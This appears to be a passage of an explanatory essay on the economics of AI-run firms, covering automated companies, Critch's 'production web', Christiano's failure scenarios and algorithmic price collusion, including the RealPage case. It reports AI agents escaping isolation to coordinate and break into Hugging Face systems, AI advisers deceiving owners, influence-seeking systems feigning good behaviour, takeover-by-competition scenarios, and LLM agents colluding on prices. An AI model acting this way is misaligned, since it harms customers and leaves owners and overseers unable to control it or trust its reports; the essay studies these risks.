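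More companies will soon have outside auditors. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promise puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump in September. (The administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI.)

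The commitments are voluntary, and the companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. As in financial auditing, an auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason not to upset it. The standards could reduce this problem by letting auditors report directly to the board and the government, and limiting what a company may redact. For Anthropic, a direct report would give the trust's directors information that neither the founders nor Claude had written.

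## Economic models of the fully automated firm

People still supervise the research that Claude leads at Anthropic. A fully automated firm would have no human staff or managers, though it could still have human owners. AI is probably not ready to run a large one, since a fixed-rule program earned more than any AI model in CEO-Bench, the simulated software company. Even so, economists have begun to model how large such firms would grow and who would make the decisions inside them. Their answers differ widely, mainly because AI could make it cheaper both to run a big organisation and to do the same work without one.

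### A company staffed by copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can. He argues that its biggest advantages would come from being digital, regardless of how intelligent it is.

A company that wants another excellent engineer today has to find, hire and train one. It could run as many copies of an AI engineer as its computers allowed. Google might have a million, each with the skills and judgement of its best people. Because the company would pay for the training once and use it in every copy, it could afford to train the original very thoroughly. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together and give each copy a different project.

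Copying would change management even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on about 30,000 middle managers. Patel imagines replacing them all with copies of an AI Pichai, which would review every code change and handle every negotiation.

The copies would also pool what they learn. A human chief executive knows the firm mostly through summaries filtered by other people. Patel's central model, "mega-Sundar", would absorb what its copies had seen through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal data or changes to its own weights. If 10,000 copies each spent a day with different customers, the central model could gain 27 years of experience overnight.

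The firm could have this central model do more analysis by buying more computing power. If getting a decision right is worth $10 billion, further analysis that raises the chance of doing so by five percentage points is worth up to $500 million. On this reasoning, Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running mega-Sundar.

Finally, a successful firm could reproduce itself. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who explains that because companies are made of people, good ones don't take over every market by cloning themselves. An automated firm could copy its staff and working methods into a new industry, so the best methods would spread much faster.

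Patel presents this as casual speculation and is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. One reason for doubt is that copies share their mistakes, as the AI chief executive and the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office did. A company run by copies of one AI could make the same error in every department.

Shareholders would still hold the residual control rights in Patel's firm, but they would struggle to use them. He expects conflicts of interest among the staff to disappear, while the conflict between shareholders and the AI running the firm gets worse. The AI would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". Dismissing the AI would also be far more disruptive than dismissing a human chief executive, because the shareholders would also lose all the staff and managers, along with most of what the company had learnt.

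### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work so well. His answer, which *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) summarises, was that using a market has costs, such as those of finding a supplier, negotiating a contract and enforcing it. A firm grows until bringing one more task inside costs as much as buying it on the market.

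Suppose a bakery can pay a courier $40 a day, but arranging and checking the deliveries takes another $15 worth of time. Its own driver would cost $40 in wages and $10 in supervision. The bakery hires the driver, because $50 is less than $55. If growth pushed the cost of supervision above $15, the bakery would switch to couriers.

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* gives a different reason why one organisation can't run everything. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a well-informed planning board could direct an entire economy. Hayek replied that nobody could gather the necessary information in one place. According to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), Hayek argued that much of this information is local and tacit, meaning people use it without being able to put it into words. It also changes quickly, so a planner who managed to collect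 it might still react too late.

Prices let people coordinate without a planner. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know about the mine. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make decisions. The same reasoning applies inside a firm, since a café's manager may know that a nearby office is about to close long before sales fall.

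Patel's firm would weaken both limits. Its copies would be cheap to supervise, and the central model would know what each of them knew.

### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model this possibility in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, building on the work of Grossman, Hart and Moore. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. All three can put effort into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. As with Hart and Moore's chef, their effort depends on who owns the assets.

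If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ. If each manager owns her café, she can still earn something should she fall out with headquarters. The model calls this α, the share of the return on her effort that she could get on her own. The parties divide the profit by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each one the average of what it adds across every order in which they could join. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to

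λ/6 if headquarters owns her café, and 1/6 + α/2 if she does.

Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Headquarters always works harder if it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certainly better above this threshold and may be better below it. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the return on effort by more than 60% for central ownership to be certainly better.

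Hayek's argument applies when a café is useless without local knowledge that only its manager can hold. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a café whose manager might leave, while a manager who doesn't own the café has less reason to learn about her customers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that the manager should own the café in this case.

AI changes the result by making the knowledge transferable. It can use sales records, transcripts and sensor data to learn patterns that no manager could have written down. Headquarters can then own both the knowledge and the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

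Headquarters also needs enough capacity to use what it knows. If a chain has N cafés and headquarters can deal with only K of them, central ownership is sure to be better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 4.8 if headquarters can handle 25 cafés, but only 1.2 if AI lets it handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers.

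A simpler example shows the trade-off between knowledge and coordination. Suppose a manager's local knowledge is worth 10 to the business, coordination from the centre would add 4, and AI can transfer a share k of the knowledge. Centralising loses whatever AI can't transfer, so it pays when

10(1 − k) < 4

which means when k is greater than 0.6. At k = 0.5 the firm would lose 5 to gain 4, and at k = 0.8 it would lose 2 to gain 4. A manager can thus lose her authority while she still knows things that headquarters doesn't.

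### How much knowledge AI can transfer

An average value of k can be misleading. Suppose AI captures 80% of the manager's knowledge on an ordinary day but only 20% on an unusual one, such as when a flood closes the main road. Centralising then gains 2 on ordinary days and loses 4 on unusual ones, so it is worthwhile only if fewer than a third of days are unusual. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations, for which AI has little data, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent times. Headquarters could hand control back on unusual days, but only if it recognised them in time.

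Staff may also hold knowledge back. Serôdio's *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* reports a finding that workers hide more of what they know when they learn that their data will train AI. Announcing a plan to centralise could therefore lower k before the plan begins.

Some firms centralised in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and headquarters staff decided what each store would stock.

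American retailing has also become more concentrated, with the four largest firms' share of sales rising from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But concentration has other causes too, including investors buying up small competitors. Mrs. Fields and Walmart are better evidence for the model because computers there took decisions away from local managers.

The model is about human managers, who work harder if they own something. An AI manager could presumably learn the neighbourhood's tastes without owning the café, so one of the main arguments for local ownership would disappear in a fully automated firm. Some local decision-making would remain. A machine on Mars, for example, can't wait for instructions from Earth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI agents far from the centre may need residual control rights for situations nobody foresaw.

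In the centralised firm, residual control belongs to headquarters and, through it, to the shareholders. They could give orders to every branch at once but would have trouble judging whether the orders were good. Chatterji and colleagues point out that machines, like people, can know things they cannot explain, and call this machine-tacit knowledge. It passes easily between machines, but the owners cannot read it. A chain with 100 human managers could at least compare their reports, whereas one with a single central model would depend on that model alone.

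### When one AI firm could serve a whole market

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains why the usual limits on a firm's size might not apply to AI. People pass on information slowly, and most would rather not work, so a large firm spends a lot on meetings and supervision. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and have no inherent dislike of work. The data each agent generates as it works can also improve every other copy, lowering the firm's costs as it grows.

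AI agents might not cooperate this well. Hadfield and Koh compare the reward a developer uses to train an AI to an incomplete contract, because neither can cover every situation. An agent can therefore work tirelessly at something slightly different from what its owner wanted.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate two abilities that Patel's sketch runs together. Competence is how well an agent does a task, and coordination is how well it works with others. In their worked example, the most productive size for a firm is

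1.75/(1 − c) − 1

where c is its members' average coordination. At c = 0.75 the best size is six, at 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.97 it is about 57. Competence does not appear in the formula. Better engineers would make each firm more productive, but the best size would stay the same unless they also coordinated better.

Once c passes 1, the limit disappears, because each extra agent makes the others more productive. A single AI firm can then supply nearly all of a large market, while human firms may survive in small ones. If coordination improves further, the AI firm keeps the market but uses fewer agents to serve it.

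In the model, a human firm could also outperform an AI that is better than each of its employees. Suppose coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. A weak skill sharply lowers the overall score, so either would score only 1.8 alone, but a balanced team scores 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would be more productive than any individual but less productive than the team. Adding copies of the AI wouldn't help in this case, because they would all have the same strengths.

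Current AI systems are poor at coordinating. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate which implies that doubling the number of agents raises output by roughly 40% to 60%, though it leaves out the value of finishing sooner. They also cite evidence that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable ones, so for now AI seems to be making new firms smaller.

Agents can also coordinate on things their owners never asked for. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software and used it to set up a message board. About 700 of them then jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A firm that depended on its agents coordinating well would need to be able to read their messages.

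Shareholders would hold residual control over a firm that served a whole market, but they would have few ways to tell whether it was well run. They would have no competitor of similar size to compare its costs with, and customers could not show dissatisfaction by leaving. Imas and colleagues stress that the giant firm results from their assumptions, and that regulation, limited computing capacity and competition among AI suppliers would probably prevent it.

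### Cheap agents could move work out of firms

AI could also make markets cheaper to use. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that agents will soon be able to compare suppliers, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them at very low cost. They expect large changes in what firms make themselves and what they buy from others, but don't claim that firms will generally shrink. *The Headless Firm* (2026) suggests that the efficient firm may become smaller, except where a business depends on highly specialised assets or records that are hard to move.

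In the bakery example, an agent that cut the cost of arranging deliveries from $15 to $1 would reduce the total cost of using a courier to $41. The bakery would save $9 a day by switching from its own driver to the courier. But if AI also cut the cost of supervising the driver to $1, both options would cost $41. The size of firms therefore depends on which of the two costs falls further, and neither Coase's theory nor the current evidence settles which will.

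If firms did break up into markets, residual control would be spread among many small owners. Each would have fewer decisions to follow and could replace a bad supplier quickly, so these owners could use their rights more easily than Patel's shareholders could. Their control would also depend on who supplied their agents. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring with them from agents that they borrow from a trading platform. A borrowed agent may work better on that platform, but it may also steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most. An owner who relied on one would have formal authority over her purchases, but the platform would have much of the effective authority.

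Responsibility could be harder to trace. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) observes that when several firms' agents share a job, the firm that does the work may not be the one that has to answer for it. Suppose a toy shop's agent hires another firm's agent to check a product's safety, and the toy later injures a child. The shop may have to defend its decision with records it doesn't hold.

### What contracts and data leave out

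Serôdio doubts that better contracts would eliminate firms. In early industrial England, merchants gave wool to home-based weavers and paid them by the piece. A merchant could specify the price and weight of the wool in a contract, but not how to set up a new machine or train an apprentice. Factories took over partly because people could learn these skills by example there.

A superhuman AI could write much longer contracts, but it still wouldn't know what the other side was hiding. An employer can't see directly how hard someone is trying, and an employee can't be sure the employer will keep its promises. Serôdio argues that employment is a way to deal with these problems. The worker accepts a fixed wage and agrees to take instructions, and the employer accepts the risk. He expects AI to draw more work into firms, even if the average firm gets smaller.

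This argument better supports the survival of firms than of jobs. If an owner can inspect an AI worker's records and test it on the same task a thousand times, the AI has far less room than a person to hide how much effort it makes. Where people keep their jobs, however, the owner keeps both the usual residual control rights and staff who can tell her what is going on.

Economists who follow Hayek and Ludwig von Mises raise a deeper objection to central planning by AI, which is that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody has to make a choice. Few people could say in advance what they would pay for an umbrella when it is raining and they are late for a train. A model trained on past purchases can produce a good estimate, but it will do worse with new products or in new circumstances.

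Murray Rothbard, another economist in this tradition, made a related argument that firms have a maximum size. A carmaker that produces its own steel can compare its mill's costs with the market price. If it owned every steel mill, there would be no market price, and it could no longer tell whether its mills were wasting money. Patel accepts a version of this point. He expects automated firms to grow much larger, but thinks their internal plans will still need the slower check of profits and losses in an outside market.

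The objection is strong against one firm that owns the whole economy, but much weaker against a very large firm with some competitors. Such a firm can still observe outside prices, and its AI can create new knowledge by running trials, such as charging different prices in different towns. Outside prices would also help the owners use their residual control rights by giving them evidence of the AI manager's performance that the manager did not produce.

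### Who should make the final decision

Even an owner with good information might be wrong to insist on making the final decision. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong in which several decision-makers handle a case one after another, and each may correct an existing mistake or add a new one. The best order depends on the ratio of each decision-maker's probability of correcting a mistake to their probability of adding one, and whoever has the highest ratio should go last.

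Suppose a manager corrects 30% of the mistakes she sees and spoils 2% of the correct decisions, a ratio of 15. An AI corrects 60% but spoils 10%, a ratio of 6, so the manager should go last. If a later model spoils only 3%, its ratio rises to 20, and the results would then be less accurate with the manager going last than with the AI going last.

The model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. If the AI's aims differ from the owner's, she may need to stop its "corrections". Human approval is therefore still worth some loss of accuracy when the owner can't be confident about the AI's aims, particularly for decisions that are hard to reverse.

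Someone must also be liable when the final decision causes harm. Hadfield and Koh suggest registering each AI agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does. However, the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an owner who told an agent only to make a million dollars might foresee very little. The law would probably have to change, because otherwise the owners who monitor their agents least could have the best defence.

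### One superintelligence or many competing minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered much more powerful systems in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes the possibility of a "singleton", a single decision-making body powerful enough to stop any rival from challenging it. A singleton could form if one project's AI improved so quickly that nobody else could catch up.

The argument depends on the speed of improvement. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its closest rival and both progress at the same rate. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is only about 19% more capable than its rival, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Bostrom took the possibility of a singleton seriously because he thought a fast transition was fairly likely.

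Residual control rights would mean little under a singleton unless it chose to respect them. Shareholders can dismiss a board because courts will enforce the vote, but no court could enforce anything against a power that controlled the police and the army. If the AI were aligned with its owners, they would control everyone else as well as their firm, but otherwise their shares would give them no control.

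Bostrom also describes a multipolar outcome, in which many powerful AI systems compete. Because firms could copy digital workers cheaply, wages would fall towards the cost of the computers that run them. People could no longer live on their wages, but those who owned land or shares might become very rich. Residual control would stay with many different owners for as long as the AI systems and governments upheld property law. Bostrom warns that this outcome might not last, since one of the competitors could still come to dominate the others. (The next section covers Andrew Critch's scenario, in which automated companies trade mainly with one another.)

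The economist Robin Hanson expects competition to continue. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy run by "ems", detailed computer simulations of particular human brains. Firms would copy the most productive people, so most ems might descend from a few hundred originals. Hanson doubts that one project could get far ahead of all the others, because he thinks progress mostly comes from many small improvements that spread between firms.

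Ems would have the motives and loyalties of the people they were copied from, so an em bookkeeper could still refuse to falsify the accounts. But so few people would be copied that ems would vary only slightly more in what they refused to do than copies of an AI model do.

Ordinary people in Hanson's scenario would live mainly on their investments, which could grow extremely fast. They would have the usual rights of shareholders but little practical chance to use them. Hanson expects a typical em (a brain emulation) to think about a thousand times as fast as a human, so em managers would experience about a thousand years between annual shareholders' meetings. Human owners would have to hire ems of their own to follow the business, and would then depend on those ems to tell them when to intervene.

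## Automated companies that trade mainly with one another

In Hanson's scenario, people can't follow what their firms do, but they still live on the profits. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how they could lose the profits too, and eventually the food and water they need. He attributes this to competition among automated companies that trade more and more with one another, forming a network he calls the "production web". Nobody in his story plans the outcome, and no single AI system causes it.

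### From a management assistant to a closed economy

The story begins with software that reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. The managers soon find that it can direct their staff and settle quarrels without them. Companies that use it outperform their competitors, which then have to adopt it too. Some companies replace their chief executives.

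The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, so they increasingly deal with each other. Construction firms, property companies, utilities and raw material suppliers trade with robotic factories that can make almost anything. Eventually the group needs nothing from companies outside it. One member develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years nearly all the human staff have left, with generous retirement packages.

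Banks run by people are too slow for automated companies, so the companies start paying each other in digital currencies, and auditors can no longer follow the records that ordinary payments leave. People enjoy plenty of cheap goods, but the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely keep it content. An antitrust lawsuit would probably fail, because American courts judge competition cases mainly by whether consumers are worse off.

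By the time people agree that the companies' aims threaten human survival, the factories are well defended and supply most of what people need, so nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they keep producing until they have used up or destroyed resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The boards have formal authority for most of this time, but they lose effective authority early, when they stop understanding what their companies do. By the end, nobody could carry out an order to stop. The online retailer in the first section lost effective authority in much the same way. The last step of the story, from cheap goods to ruined farmland, is much harder to explain, because the companies' owners also need food.

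### Why removing one company would not stop it

Critch argues that the production web would survive the replacement of any company or AI system in it. He calls such a process "robust", because it continues despite disturbances, and "agent-agnostic", because it matters little who carries out each step. He gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people may lead at different times.

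He retells the story with different details to make the point. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries must follow or fall behind. In the fastest version, which takes only a couple of years, software organisations build free houses and farms, so people have little wish to oppose them.

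All the versions end the same way, but Critch wrote the endings, so they illustrate his claim without proving it. The better argument is that competition can shrink a careful company's share of the market. Suppose there are 100 companies of equal size, and 99 of them grow by 10% a year. The other company's board reviews every large decision, and it grows by only 5%. After 20 years its share of the market has fallen from 1% to about 0.4%, with little effect on the other 99. If a court closed one of the fast companies, the others would take its customers.

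Critch therefore wants to make each AI system care about keeping people alive and in control, and also to reduce the pressure, for example through agreements or rules that bind every company. If all 100 companies had to review their large decisions, the careful board would lose nothing by reviewing its own.

Governments have imposed such rules before. Many banned child labour, although a factory that employed children could undercut one that didn't. Competition between countries makes this harder, as LoPucki found with the states that sell company charters, but it has not prevented it. (Kulveit and colleagues extend Critch's argument beyond companies, as the next section explains.)

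### A company that serves nobody

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander had described a similar economy five years earlier, in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the supply chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

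The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each replacement is profitable. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy still grows, but its growth no longer serves any human purpose.

In Alexander's simplest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they could expand forever without a human customer.

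He also gives a good reason to doubt that this would happen. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to companies that sold to people, so every chain of customers should end with somebody who wants something. Every chain of owners should end with a person too, which makes humans the "stockholders of last resort". A very long chain could still drift from its original purpose by accident. For instance, if each company in a chain of 100 served 99% of the purpose of the one before it, only about 37% of the original purpose would remain.

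Bayern's memberless company would be an exception to the rule about owners. Alexander considers a similar case, a charity that runs itself and funds mathematical research. He is not very worried, because its influence would be limited to its share of wealth. If it held 0.1%, people would still direct the other 99.9%. This argument depends on the charity's share staying small, but the share might grow if the charity reinvested everything and people didn't.

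Alexander does not expect an ascended economy, because he thinks a superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

### Profits that owners cannot use

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains how owners could lose control while their accounts looked excellent. He argues that trial and error makes AI very good at goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. People would choose measurable stand-ins for what they want, and powerful AI systems would pursue the stand-ins until achieving them no longer gave people what they wanted.

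Investors would nominally own shares in increasingly profitable companies. When they tried to use the profits to change something, their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded. The models that scored well in CEO-Bench after losing their customers are a mild case of the same problem, but a human owner could have seen that the customers were gone. Christiano worries about a world too complicated for people to check such things.

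He also warns that training can reward systems that seek influence, because they will perform well for as long as doing so gains them more of it. Testing for good behaviour might then select the systems best at appearing to behave well. An automated company might one day disappear with the money it controls. In a war or after a serious cyberattack, many systems might fail or stop obeying at once, and people might be unable to recover.

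Both dangers come from AI systems whose aims differ from their owners'. Critch thinks competition could cause a disaster even if each system were fairly well aligned with its own company, and Christiano challenged him on this in the comments on his post.

### What happens to the shareholders' money

Christiano objected that an aligned company could do almost everything the companies in the story do and still benefit its owners. It would automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then hand the proceeds to its shareholders. If oxygen ran short, the shareholders would want oxygen, and their AI would work as hard to secure it as other systems worked to secure electricity. Christiano could not see where in the story companies stop aiming to benefit their shareholders.

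Critch replied that human control disappears gradually. At first, the AI chief executive meets the directors regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them, even if it warns that it will then serve them less well. Each board wants the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Each concession makes sense for the individual company, but together these concessions leave all the companies outside human control.

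Christiano sees a standard example of misalignment in an AI that satisfies its board from day to day while drifting away from what the directors really want. If he is right, the story is mostly a reason to work on alignment. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and expects competition to gradually reduce it.

Another commenter pointed out that maximising share value is not the same as benefiting shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the river its shareholders drink from. So an AI could serve the company's official goal faithfully and still harm its owners.

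Critch argued more broadly that organisations whose only plan is to acquire more tend to outcompete those that spend on human ends, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano agreed about the direction of this effect but thought it was extremely slow. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income while others save 99% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy is 10,000 times as large.

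A comparison of two hypothetical companies can test this. Each starts with $100 million of capital and earns 10% on it a year. One reinvests all its earnings and has $11.7 billion after 50 years. The other pays dividends, and the table shows three versions of it. In the third, regular checks by the board also reduce its return from 10% to 7%. The last column assumes a fixed supply of farmland whose price rises in line with the two companies' combined capital.

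| The company that pays dividends | First annual dividend | Annual dividend after 50 years | Its share of the two companies' capital | Farmland the dividend buys, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays out 10% of profits | $1 million | $74 million | 39% | 78% |
| Pays out 50% of profits | $5 million | $57 million | 9% | 18% |
| Pays out 10%, with costly checks | $0.7 million | $15 million | 15% | 31% |

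In every version, shareholders receive at least eleven times as much money as at the start, which supports Christiano. Paying dividends makes a company relatively smaller without making its owners poor. Critch's worry shows up in the last column, because money buys less when richer buyers bid for the same land. Even there, a company that pays out a tenth of its profits and has no other handicap falls behind slowly.

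The company that reinvests everything also has shareholders. If its AI will pay them whenever they ask, they own $11.7 billion and have chosen to leave it invested. Accumulation harms them only if they can't get the money out, which may happen because the AI refuses or because the board has given up the power to make it pay. If the company never had an owner, there is no shareholder to withdraw the money.

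Christiano and Critch therefore disagree mainly about how much growth a company must sacrifice to stay answerable to people. Christiano thinks the sacrifice is tiny if each AI is well aligned. Critch accepts that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thinks that ignoring their wishes could give a company a decisive advantage early on. The size of the sacrifice matters because, if checks kept reducing the growth of the third version of the company by three percentage points a year, its share of the capital would fall to about 0.1% after 200 years.

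There is a little evidence that checks currently slow work down. At Anthropic, human review of Claude's code has become the bottleneck. But reviewers check Claude's work because they can't yet rely on it, so better alignment might reduce the delay, as Christiano would expect.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that governments would let the race continue. He argued that a handful of powers control much of the world economy and regulate companies for far less serious reasons than human extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn these powers in time. Critch still saw a 10% or greater chance of human extinction this century from a race between cultures, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single power.

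The discussion also covered why the AI executives wouldn't negotiate a truce themselves. Critch mentioned competition law as one obstacle, since companies that agree to produce less may be breaking it. But research on pricing has found that software can sometimes restrain competition without any agreement.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Alexander mentions a book about fly genetics whose price rose above $20 million because two sellers used automatic pricing. One program set its price just below its rival's and the other about 27% above, so each round of changes raised both prices by roughly a quarter. Neither owner wanted this result, although both programs followed their owners' rules.

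A person could spot that blunder immediately. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that programs can learn to avoid competing, which is more worrying. The researchers put two simple learning programs in a simulated market, each selling a slightly different product. In each period the programs chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above what a monopoly would charge. They could see the previous period's prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them how the market worked.

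The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for every action in every situation. After each sale, a program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

new score = (1 − α) · old score + α · (profit + δ · best score available next)

Here α is the weight on new experience, and δ is the value of next period's profit relative to today's. The programs pick prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the highest-scoring price. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and normally stopped a session once neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods.

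To measure the result, they compared the average profit π with the profit under competition, πᴺ, and under a monopoly, πᴹ:

(π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

On a scale where zero means full competition and one means perfect collusion, the programs scored between 0.7 and 0.9. For a product that cost $1 to make, competition would have led to a price of about $1.47 and a monopoly to about $1.93. The programs usually settled on a price between the two.

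The programs had learnt to punish price cuts, so their high prices were not simply a failure to learn. If one program cut its price, a spell of low prices followed before both gradually returned to the old level, which made price cuts unprofitable. Programs without a memory could not punish each other, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level. The score also fell from over 0.8 to 0.16 when the programs gave much less weight to future profits. Collusion weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four.

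The main weakness is that, with typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. That would take more than 2,300 years if prices changed once a day, or about 19 months if they changed every minute. A shop would probably have replaced its software long before then, although prices began to rise well before the programs settled.

### Language models do it faster

Language models remove most of that delay because they are already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used the same kind of market, but with GPT-4 setting each seller's price for 300 periods. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its user's long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that its competitor was an AI. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

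The researchers compared two versions of the agent's instructions, and prices rose above the competitive level with both. The first version included a reminder not to undermine profitability. The second included a note that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. With the first version, prices were clearly higher and total profits were close to a monopoly's. An owner could easily write such a reminder without realising that it would make her AI compete less.

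Of the 239 sentences in the agents' notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, which helps to explain the agents' pricing. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent set substantially higher prices, so the notes influenced its decisions as well as describing them. The main results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

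Models can coordinate on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and ended up dividing the market between them. The models in Vending-Bench Arena went further and arranged prices by email, but a court can deal with an explicit agreement like that more easily.

These experiments support one part of Critch's argument, that separate systems can together produce a result nobody ordered. They don't support the part that Christiano disputes, because the AI systems earned their owners extra money at customers' expense. The simulated companies also sold to ordinary buyers rather than to each other, and their owners could have changed the instructions or switched the systems off at any time.

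In one respect the results count against Critch, because the pricing programs managed to stop racing and the companies he describes cannot. AI chief executives might also manage to slow down together if their boards wanted them to. This would be harder for them, because a seller can see a competitor's price and respond the next day, but a company can't easily see whether a competitor's board has stopped checking its AI.

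### The case against RealPage

American landlords have used pricing software on a large scale. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend apartment rents. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025.

In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data about leases, applications and expected vacancies, which its software used to recommend rents to competing landlords. The department argued that this was an unlawful agreement to share information. It also alleged that the landlords had agreed to align their pricing by using software they knew was designed to do so, and that rules in the software, called "guardrails", tended to push rents higher than competition would have.

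Newsday reports that landlords did not have to accept RealPage's recommendations, so each kept formal authority over its rents. But a landlord who rejected a recommendation would be trusting its own judgment over a program with access to competitors' private figures. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, RealPage's information gave it some effective authority.

RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025, without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. It had to follow these terms while the court considered them:

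- When recommending a rent, the software may generally use only the landlord's own data and public information.
- RealPage may train its models on competitors' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- It may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation. If the software accepts recommendations automatically, each landlord must set the limits for this individually.
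- Limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months.

In a separate case brought by renters, a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The money is for people who rented apartments covered by the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court had not decided who was right.

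### What competition law does not reach

The government's case depended on what people had done. Landlords signed contracts, handed over confidential data and attended meetings where competitors discussed prices. The settlement deals mainly with these actions. Common Dreams quotes Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, calling it a "sham" because landlords can also fix prices using public data.

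The case would be even harder without a shared supplier. Suppose two landlords each give a different language model the advertised rents in their city and tell it to maximise long-run profit. Each model learns that the other will match any reduction, so neither reduces its rents. The tenants pay about as much as they would under a cartel, but the landlords have never spoken to each other. Price-fixing breaks the Sherman Act only if there is an agreement, and Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements.

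Regulators could still ask what a landlord knew about its software. Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He said that a company can't claim to take competition law seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. His warning might encourage landlords to test their software, but it doesn't make high prices illegal without an agreement.

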